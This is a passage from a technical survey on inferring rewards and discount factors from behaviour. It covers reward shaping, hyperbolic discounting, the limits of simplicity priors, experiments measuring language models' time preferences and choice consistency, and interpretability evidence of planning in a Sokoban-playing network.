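r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × expected Φ(next state) − Φ(s)

The potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted at the next step, so only the starting state's potential is left. Every policy's value from state s therefore falls by Φ(s), and the ranking of policies stays the same.

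In the two rooms with γ = 0.5, let Φ be 2 for room A and 4 for room B. The reward for staying in A becomes 1 + 0.5 × 2 − 2 = 0. The reward for staying in B also becomes 0, and the reward for moving becomes −1 from A to B and −3 from B to A.

| Policy | From A, original | From A, shaped | From B, original | From B, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 2 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Stay put | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
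| Always B | 1 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| Swap | −1.33 | −3.33 | −0.67 | −4.67 |

The value of every action falls by 2 in room A and by 4 in room B. The original rewards describe a robot that prefers room B, and the shaped ones describe a robot that has no preference between the rooms and dislikes moving. At γ = 0.5, we cannot distinguish the two from any behaviour in these rooms, even if the choices are noisy. At γ = 0.9, the original rewards favour moving to B, while the shaped ones still favour staying put.

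Adding the same constant to every reward also leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged if the agent can't affect how long the task lasts. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that the constant matters if the agent can, because a bonus for every step gives it a reason to keep going. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, from a fixed distribution of starting states, behaviour determines rewards only up to shaping and arbitrary changes in states the agent never visits.

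### How a second environment helps

Changing the delays distinguishes between the two explanations of the payment choice. The table gives the share of choices that go to A, assuming σ stays the same and waiting itself has no reward.

| Choice | Impatient: A = 1, B = 2, γ = 0.4 | Patient: A = 2, B = 1, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| A now or B one step later | 73% | 73% |
| A now or B now | 0.7% | 71% |
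| A or B, both one step later | 12% | 69% |

We can tell which payment the agent prefers by offering both immediately. We can then find γ by delaying both by one step, which multiplies the log-odds by γ. For the impatient agent, the log-odds go from −5 to −2, so γ is 0.4. With all three choices, we can also calculate both rewards in units of σ.

If the agent always takes the better option, the second choice still helps, but less. An agent that takes B when both are immediate values B more, so its γ must be below A's reward divided by B's. An agent that takes A both times values A more, so its γ could be anything.

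Cao and colleagues prove a general version for noisy choice. Suppose two agents have the same reward but different known discount factors, or act in environments where the same actions lead to different places. If the two situations differ enough, at most one reward fits both agents, apart from an added constant. The two rooms meet this condition with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the method fails when one shaping in the first environment and another in the second produce the same new reward, which then fits both agents.

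The analyst has to know the discount factors for this to work. Yao and colleagues tested what happens when the analyst doesn't, using simulated experts who share a reward but have different discount factors. In one small problem with two experts, they found a reward that fitted perfectly for every pair of discount factors they tried. About 40 per cent of those rewards predicted poorly in new tasks. With three experts, in this problem and two others, only the true discount factors had a reward that fitted. These tests used the experts' exact policies, so real data would leave more uncertainty.

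Economists often use an anchor instead of a second environment. They assume they know the reward for one action in each state, such as zero for quitting, and calculate the other rewards from it. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with a wrong anchor still fits the observed behaviour perfectly, but its predictions for a changed environment may be wrong.

### Agents that don't discount exponentially

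All these results assume exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate (2025) extend the analysis to other discount functions, including the hyperbolic weights 1/(1+t), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. They consider the same committed, naive and foresighted agents as before, but call the committed agents "resolute" and the foresighted ones "sophisticated".

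Their example is a person deciding whether to join a gym. The rewards are −1 for joining, −16 for exercising at the next step, and 30 for enjoying the results one step after that. Going home is worth 0 at any point. With hyperbolic weights, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. The committed person joins and exercises, the naive one joins and then goes home, and the foresighted one never joins because they predict they would go home.

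An analyst who assumed exponential discounting could explain two of the three people with the correct rewards and the wrong γ. The committed person looks like someone with a γ above 0.59, and the foresighted person like someone with a γ below 0.53. The naive person, however, gives up 1 by joining and gets nothing in return, which is not optimal under these rewards at any γ, so the analyst would have to conclude that joining is pleasant in itself.

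Assuming the correct discounting and the correct kind of agent does not remove the ambiguity. Compare the original rewards with a second set:

| | Original rewards | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −2 |
| Enjoying the results | 30 | 2 |
| Naive person's value of joining | 1 | 1 |
| Naive person's value of exercising after joining | −1 | −1 |
| Value of exercising after joining, γ = 0.9 | 11 | −0.2 |

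A naive hyperbolic person behaves identically under both sets. With noisy choice and σ = 1, this person joins 73 per cent of the time and then exercises 27 per cent of the time. But under the first set the person wants to be fit and fails to follow through, while under the second they enjoy having a membership and don't think exercise is worth it. A helper advising this person as if they had a γ of 0.9 would recommend exercise under the first set but not the second.

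Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is widespread. For naive and foresighted agents with noisy choice, behaviour determines the reward up to a generalised form of shaping, which changes all the action values in a state by the same amount. They don't determine the exact ambiguity for committed agents, whose choices can depend on the time as well as the state. Suppose two discount functions give the next step different weights. Then, for all three kinds of agent and in nearly every environment with episodes of limited length, every reward has an alternative that produces the same behaviour under the first function but different behaviour under the second. The behaviour can differ even when the two functions give the next step the same weight. For example, γ = 0.5 gives it the same weight as the hyperbolic curve does, but at that discount rate the first set of gym rewards favours going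 home at once and the second favours joining.

We generally cannot work out from a hyperbolic agent's behaviour what it would do if it discounted exponentially. This seriously limits attempts to infer people's preferences and then correct for their impatience.

### When the assumed discount is slightly wrong

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that a small error in γ can cause a large error in the inferred reward under any choice rule that is unaffected by reward shaping, including the standard noisy rule. Under the standard rule, a wrong noise level does no harm. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds the same problem when the analyst is slightly wrong about where actions lead.

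This is because shaping cancels out only at the γ used to construct it. Suppose the original two-room rewards are shaped at γ = 0.9, with a potential of 1,000 for room B and 0 for room A. Staying in A still earns 1, moving to B earns 899, staying in B earns −98 and moving back earns −1,000. The best policy is still "always B" at γ = 0.9, but it becomes "always A" at γ = 0.91 because the potentials no longer cancel.

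*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports more encouraging results. It shows that, under certain assumptions about the model of the person, a more accurate model leads to a more accurate reward. In simulations with various biases, small errors in the model also did not cause large errors in the reward. These findings are compatible with the negative result, which concerns what can happen without such assumptions, when nothing rules out extreme rewards like those in the last example. An analyst can reduce the danger by limiting the size of the rewards in advance and repeating the inference with several nearby values of γ.

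### Separating preferences from irrationality

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann drop the earlier assumption that the analyst knows how the agent chooses. They call the agent's choice rule, including all its biases, a planner, which is a function that turns a reward into a policy. The analyst sees only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward from it.

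Any reward is then consistent with the observed policy, because some planner would produce that policy from it. The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and they argue against this remedy in two steps.

The first step is to construct three simple but useless explanations:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces the observed policy whatever the reward.
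- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what the policy does and 0 otherwise, and maximises its immediate reward.
- The agent gets −1 for doing what the policy does and 0 otherwise, and minimises its immediate reward.

Each needs only a few lines of code in addition to the policy. No explanation can be much simpler than the policy, because applying the planner to the reward produces the policy. These three are therefore close to the simplest available.

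The second step is to argue that a reasonable explanation is more complex, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate or for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present this step as a conjecture, and it is weaker than the first. A complicated explanation can still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If people really act on something like desires and biases, a program that simulates those might be shorter than any other program for the same policy. The three useless explanations would then be slightly longer, because they have to contain that program.

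Another part of their argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. One can reverse the sign of the correct reward and have the planner reverse it back before using it. The policy is the same and the program is barely longer, but the reward is now the opposite of what the person wants. Simplicity gives almost no reason to reject this explanation, and a machine that acted on it would do the person the greatest possible harm.

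### Adding assumptions, environments or statements

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a plausible reward or as nearly rational behaviour. One such assumption, that people do better than chance at getting what they want, excludes the reversed reward. They see promise in an early method that starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent.

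If the analyst knows a person's bias, it can help them infer the reward. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards of different sizes near a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the analyst can't tell which one is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

Observing the agent in more environments helps only if the analyst has already restricted the planner. Two environments were enough to separate the impatient agent from the patient one when the choice rule was fixed. If the planner is unrestricted, the choices in all the environments together form one longer policy, and the same useless explanations fit it.

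A natural alternative is to ask people what they want. If the gym member says "I wish I had gone", that seems to be evidence for the original rewards. But making the statement is also behaviour, and someone who wanted to appear health-conscious might say the same. To rely on it, we have to assume that it is sincere and that people know their own preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the values people report change with the order of the questions. Statements still seem useful, since people often agree about when someone is being irrational, but Armstrong and Mindermann think this agreement comes from assumptions people already share.

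### What to vary when testing for a single reward

Before collecting data, an examiner should write down the choice rule, the possible discount functions and what the state contains. The examiner can then vary the following, retraining a frozen policy each time unless its inputs show the change:

- **The delay before both payments.** With a constant γ, each extra step multiplies the log-odds by the same number. For the impatient agent they go from −5 to −2 to −0.8. A hyperbolic agent that matched the first two figures would reach −1.25 at the third. If the preference reverses as the delay grows, no fixed rewards for the two payments fit with any constant γ.
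- **Which payment comes first.** The three choices in the payment table determine both rewards and γ, so they predict a fourth choice, between B now and A one step later. The patient agent should take A 67 per cent of the time and the impatient one almost never. A clear miss counts against a single reward and discount factor.
- **Where actions lead, or the chance that the task ends.** A known chance of ending at each step lowers the effective γ without changing the rewards. If no reward fits the behaviour both before and after the change, the agent is not maximising one reward under the assumed choice rule.
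- **The starting state and the route to it.** Starting the agent in places it normally avoids provides evidence about rewards there. The examiner can also bring it to the same state by different routes. If its choice probabilities depend on the route, no Markov reward can explain them under the noisy-choice rule.

If a set of assumptions fails to fit the observed behaviour, at least one of them is wrong, but it may not be the one about the reward. Most of the pricing sellers that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso audited had trained on profit but had not learned a best response. An analyst who assumed best responses would have had to conclude, wrongly, that profit was not their reward.

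## Testing neural networks for stable time preferences and internal plans

The payment choices in the last section revealed a discount factor only because the agent's choice rule stayed the same throughout. An experimenter can put thousands of payment questions to one language model, but then has to find out whether the answers reflect one time preference or change with the wording. Researchers can also look inside some networks for whatever produces the choices.

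### Fitting a discount curve

The usual test has four steps:

1. Offer a fixed sum now, such as $1,000, or a different sum after a delay.
2. Keep the delay fixed and vary the later sum. The sum at which the model picks each option half the time is the indifference point.
3. Repeat this for other delays. Dividing $1,000 by each indifference point gives the weight on a dollar at that delay.
4. Fit an exponential curve, γⁿ, and a hyperbolic curve, 1/(1+kn), where n is the delay and k sets the steepness. Compare how far each one misses the weights.

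The indifference points in this example are invented:

| Delay in months | Indifference point | Weight | Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | Exponential, γ = 0.931 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1,450 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 10 | $2,050 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 20 | $3,000 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 40 | $4,800 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The hyperbolic curve misses by 0.011 on average. The best exponential curve misses by 0.064, because a curve that falls fast enough to fit the first ten months is close to zero at forty.

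In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran this test with delays of 1 to 60 months and later sums of up to $30,000. A hyperbolic curve fitted the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely, while an exponential one fitted poorly. Hyperbolic fits improved with model scale, and exponential fits got worse. However, the main analysis left out models whose answers produced no consistent curve, so the trend applies only to models that met this consistency requirement.

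Mazeika and colleagues conclude from the hyperbolic shape that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The shape alone doesn't support this, because the weight also depends on k. With k = 1 per month, a dollar forty months away would have a weight of 0.024, less than half its weight under the exponential curve in the table.

The curve also does not show that GPT-4o would reverse its preferences as payments came closer. An agent whose hyperbolic weights are tied to fixed calendar dates never reverses its preferences, yet it would give the same answers to all these questions. To distinguish it from an agent that does reverse, researchers would have to ask about two future payments, then ask again once the earlier one is due.

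### Smooth curves and unstable answers

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) report less orderly results in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. They gave several models 27 standard questions that psychologists use to estimate a person's k per day. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, had a k of 0.0025, compared with about 0.013 for people. At these rates, $100 in 100 days is worth $80 now to the model and $43 to a person, so the model looks much more patient.

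They then searched for the indifference point of each question separately, raising the later sum to as much as 20 times the immediate one. By this measure, the same model's k averaged 0.076, which would make it much less patient than people. A model with one hyperbolic curve would have the same k for every question, but this model's k had a median of 0.018 and a maximum of 0.657. The larger Qwen3-8B had an indifference point within that range for only 8 of the 27 questions.

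Writing out its reasoning before answering made Qwen3-4B less responsive to the amounts offered. It chose $31 now over $620 in a week, citing "immediate access" to the $31. When it played a heroin user, it chose $47 now over $924 in 160 days, but switched to the delayed payment when that rose to $925. It gave nearly identical reasoning for both answers.

These results don't contradict the smooth curve for GPT-4o. The models are different, and Mazeika and colleagues' own trend would lead us to expect worse fits from small ones. The first study used one immediate sum and delays in months, while the second used 27 combinations of sum and delay in days. The first study also pooled many answers before fitting a curve, which can hide large differences between them. A search for separate indifference points in large models would settle whether their preferences are really more stable. It should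 include people too, since the human figure of 0.013 comes from the questionnaire, not the search.

*Sparks of Rationality* (January 2026) asked models to weigh the payoff from waiting against the delay. It found that most models, including several that reason before answering, lacked the regular pattern we would expect, which is to wait more often when the extra payment is larger or the delay shorter. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' choices change between prompts that stress the future and prompts that stress the present. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later payments under the future-oriented prompts. A discount rate fitted to a model's choices therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

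### The order of the options and the deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested 30 models on a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Some prompts added a date by which the money was needed. If that date was two years away, only the six-month option could help. Each model answered 960 prompts, which varied the date, the sums, the wording and the order of the options.

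| Model | Chose ten years, no deadline, six-month option first | Chose ten years, no deadline, ten-year option first | Chose ten years, two-year deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% | 1% |

Without a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly picked whichever option came second, so its choosing the ten-year option 55 per cent of the time overall doesn't show a mild preference for waiting. With a two-year deadline, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 always picked whichever option came first, so its 50 per cent split between the two doesn't show indifference either. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 had much more stable preferences. Without a deadline, GPT-5.4 also responded to reward size, choosing the ten-year option 62.5 per cent of the time for $100,000 and always for $300,000.

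Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute the Claude models' good results with deadlines to a simple rule, "under ten years, take the short-term option", rather than to reasoning about delivery dates. The evidence for this is weak for Claude Opus 4.7, because a model that understood the question perfectly would also switch at ten years, when the larger sum arrives. Moving the delivery date to four years would distinguish the two explanations, since a model that reasons about delivery should then switch at four.

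### Testing for any consistent utility

An easier requirement is that some utility function fits the choices, whatever its discounting. Economists test this with budgets. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on money now and money later. When a present dollar costs $1 and a later one costs $2, it buys $2 now and $4 later. When the prices swap, it buys $4 now and $2 later. Each time, the other bundle would have cost only $8. The first choice therefore implies that the model prefers the first bundle, and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function that values more money can fit both.

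The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including those that run through a chain of choices. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) explains the economist Sydney Afriat's theorem that a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function could have produced it. A common consistency score measures how far all the budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear. In the example, the score is 0.8, because the rejected $8 bundles become unaffordable once the $10 budgets fall below $8.

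*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which a GPT model divided budgets involving risk, time, other people and consumption, sometimes more consistently than people do. But a model can score highly on consistency with very simple behaviour. A model that always spends its whole budget on immediate money perfectly satisfies the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), and so does one that spends everything on the first good listed, if the order never changes. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes a direct check for order bias: an indifferent model without the bias should give each answer label half the probability. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the results of revealed-preference tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices.

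Researchers also look for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing at random produces a cycle in a quarter of triples. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between hypothetical outcomes and found cycles in less than 1 per cent of triples for the largest models they tested. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead required 20 models to start on the tasks they chose. Cycles again became rarer as capability rose, though several models strongly favoured one position in the list. The tasks had no delays, so these results support a stable ranking of tasks but do not measure discounting.

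### From answering questions to acting

A utility that predicts a model's choices very well may not govern what the model does elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. The utilities predicted 94 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, after being told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won.

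If the fitted utilities motivated the models, the models should have done better work for outcomes they ranked highly. Blind judges, also language models, preferred that work 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The judges preferred work from models urged to make an effort over work from ordinary prompts 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models could do better and the judges could detect the difference. Promising to fund something harmful made the work worse.

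Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of motivation. Their conclusion is convincing for effort on assigned writing, but developers train assistants to do good work whoever benefits, so the lack of an effect on effort may be an intended result of training. Preferences could still affect which task a model picks, as they did in the experiment by Wang, Lobanova and colleagues. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers with their play in strategic games and found that preferences inferred from the answers did not consistently explain the play.

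Cook and colleagues studied time preference in a job search, where a worker repeatedly chooses between accepting a wage offer and waiting for another. Each choice reveals something about the worker's patience. Suppose offers of 10 and 20 are equally likely, an accepted job lasts forever, and an unemployed worker earns nothing. Rejecting 10 is worthwhile only if γ is above 2/3. If a worker rejects 10 today and accepts it tomorrow in the same situation, no single γ fits both choices unless the worker is exactly indifferent. Cook and colleagues report stable discounting under tightly controlled prompts, but they found that a utility function fitted the search decisions less consistently than choices in one-shot games, and that the preferences were more fragile.

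*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) describes a longer test. At each of 20 steps, a model could claim a reward of 1 or wait, and it got 2 if it never claimed. Under any exponential or hyperbolic discount curve, waiting becomes more attractive as the end approaches. With a constant discount factor γ, an agent twenty steps from the reward of 2 should wait if γ is above 0.966, while an agent one step away should wait if γ is above 0.5. A discounting agent should therefore claim at the first step or not at all.

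Eight older or smaller models claimed early in about one run in six. In roughly a tenth of all runs, they waited for at least one step and then claimed. Neither curve can explain this, but occasional mistakes could, because a slip rate below 1 per cent per step adds up to a tenth over twenty steps. The models cited impulse for 43 per cent of early claims and 16 per cent of late ones, for which they more often cited costs and benefits or fatigue. Bogdanov and colleagues treat these reasons as text, not as reliable accounts of what caused the claims. The models also had to write "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow", which closely follows a famous psychology experiment, and many prompts told them to play a child or someone who craved the reward, so some of the behaviour may be imitation of familiar stories.

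### Time preference inside a language model

Looking inside the network can show whether anything in it works like a time preference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used three main methods to study Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a language model with 36 layers.

The first step was to train probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from the network's internal activity. At layer 26, a probe distinguished short-term from long-term answers with 99.2 per cent accuracy. This shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it.

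To find which components affect the choice, the researchers ran the model on two similar prompts with different time horizons, copied one component's activity from one run into the other, and checked whether the choice changed. The components that affected the choice were mostly in layers 17 to 35. Among those that move information between words, one in layer 24 had the largest effect. The activity there arranged time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries. As the model moved from reading the question to starting its answer, this scale turned into a signal for either the short-term or the long-term option.

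Finally, they added a "long-term" direction to the network's activity. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of a long-term completion over a short-term one by about 3.4. It also shifted free-form advice towards resilience and redesign, while the opposite change shifted it towards urgent first steps. Stronger changes made the text incoherent. The effect was weak at layer 26, even though the probe worked best there.

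So changing the activity changed the choices. But these tests measured a general lean towards long-term answers, not indifference points, so they don't show that the direction works like a discount rate. The same layers also contain unrelated information. For example, a probe could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether earlier steps in a calculation had gone wrong. Although Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had an ordered scale inside it, it still picked the first option whenever the deadline was two years away.

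### Finding plans in a Sokoban network

The best evidence of internal planning comes from a simpler network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by reinforcement learning alone, with no built-in simulator or search procedure. It has three layers and updates each one three times before every move.

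In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions. They tested for this in three stages.

The researchers guessed that the network might store a plan by representing, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either value could be "never" if that event would not happen. Probes predicted these values far better from the network's internal activity than from the board alone. Each probe needed only the activity at the matching square, so the network's activity is laid out like a map of the board.

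In the second stage, the researchers watched the plans develop. They drew the probes' readings as arrows on the board, and the arrows formed routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. Sometimes a direct but blocked route appeared first and a longer one replaced it. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the readings became more accurate with each update, as expected if the network was using the time to improve its plan.

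The researchers then altered the network's plans. They built 200 levels in which the player could walk a short or a long way, and 200 in which it could push a box a short or a long way. The network normally takes the short route. The researchers added the activity that represents "never" to squares on the short route, and the activity that represents the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as successful only if the network solved the level by the long route.

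| Layer changed | Long walk | Long walk, random change | Long push | Long push, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes of similar size sometimes worked too, so simply disturbing the activity on the short route can divert the player. But the chosen changes worked much more often, which is strong evidence that the network uses these plans when it moves. The plans also emerged at about the same point in training as the ability to solve extra levels after standing still.

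The evidence on how the network evaluates a plan is weaker, consisting mainly of examples in which a bad route disappears. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism in a similar network. Certain channels of its activity store future moves, and learned connections extend each route by one square in the right direction. An obstacle produces a negative signal that travels back along the route and erases its last few steps, so another route can replace it. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another game and in a different type of network, but it is still unknown whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in a general environment.

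### Why a plan is not evidence of one fixed goal

An agent can maximise a fixed objective without planning. In the two-room example, a table that lists "go to B" for both rooms maximises the discounted return at γ = 0.9 but contains no predictions. An agent can also plan without having one fixed objective. The naive agent with hyperbolic weights makes a careful plan at each step and abandons it at the next.

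When its Sokoban plan is altered, the network can change its route and still solve the puzzle, which is some evidence of a goal separate from any particular route. But solving the puzzle was the goal in every level, so the experiment can't show whether the network would keep that goal when others competed with it. The probes read future moves and pushes, which don't reveal how much the network values outcomes or how steeply it discounts them.

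Measuring the network's discounting would require puzzles with a trade-off over time. Suppose each box on a target is worth 1. A quick route places one box after 5 steps and blocks the rest, while a slow route places all four at step 20. The slow route is better if 4γ¹⁵ is above 1, so γ must be above about 0.91. If the slow route took 35 steps, the threshold would be about 0.95. An experimenter could vary these delays across many layouts, record which route the network takes, and use the probes to check which routes it considered. If a single γ predicted when the network switched routes in every layout, that would be evidence of a stable time preference. If the switching point changed with the position of the walls, the network would be either planning without a stable time preference or failing to find the slow route in some layouts. The probes could help detect those failures.
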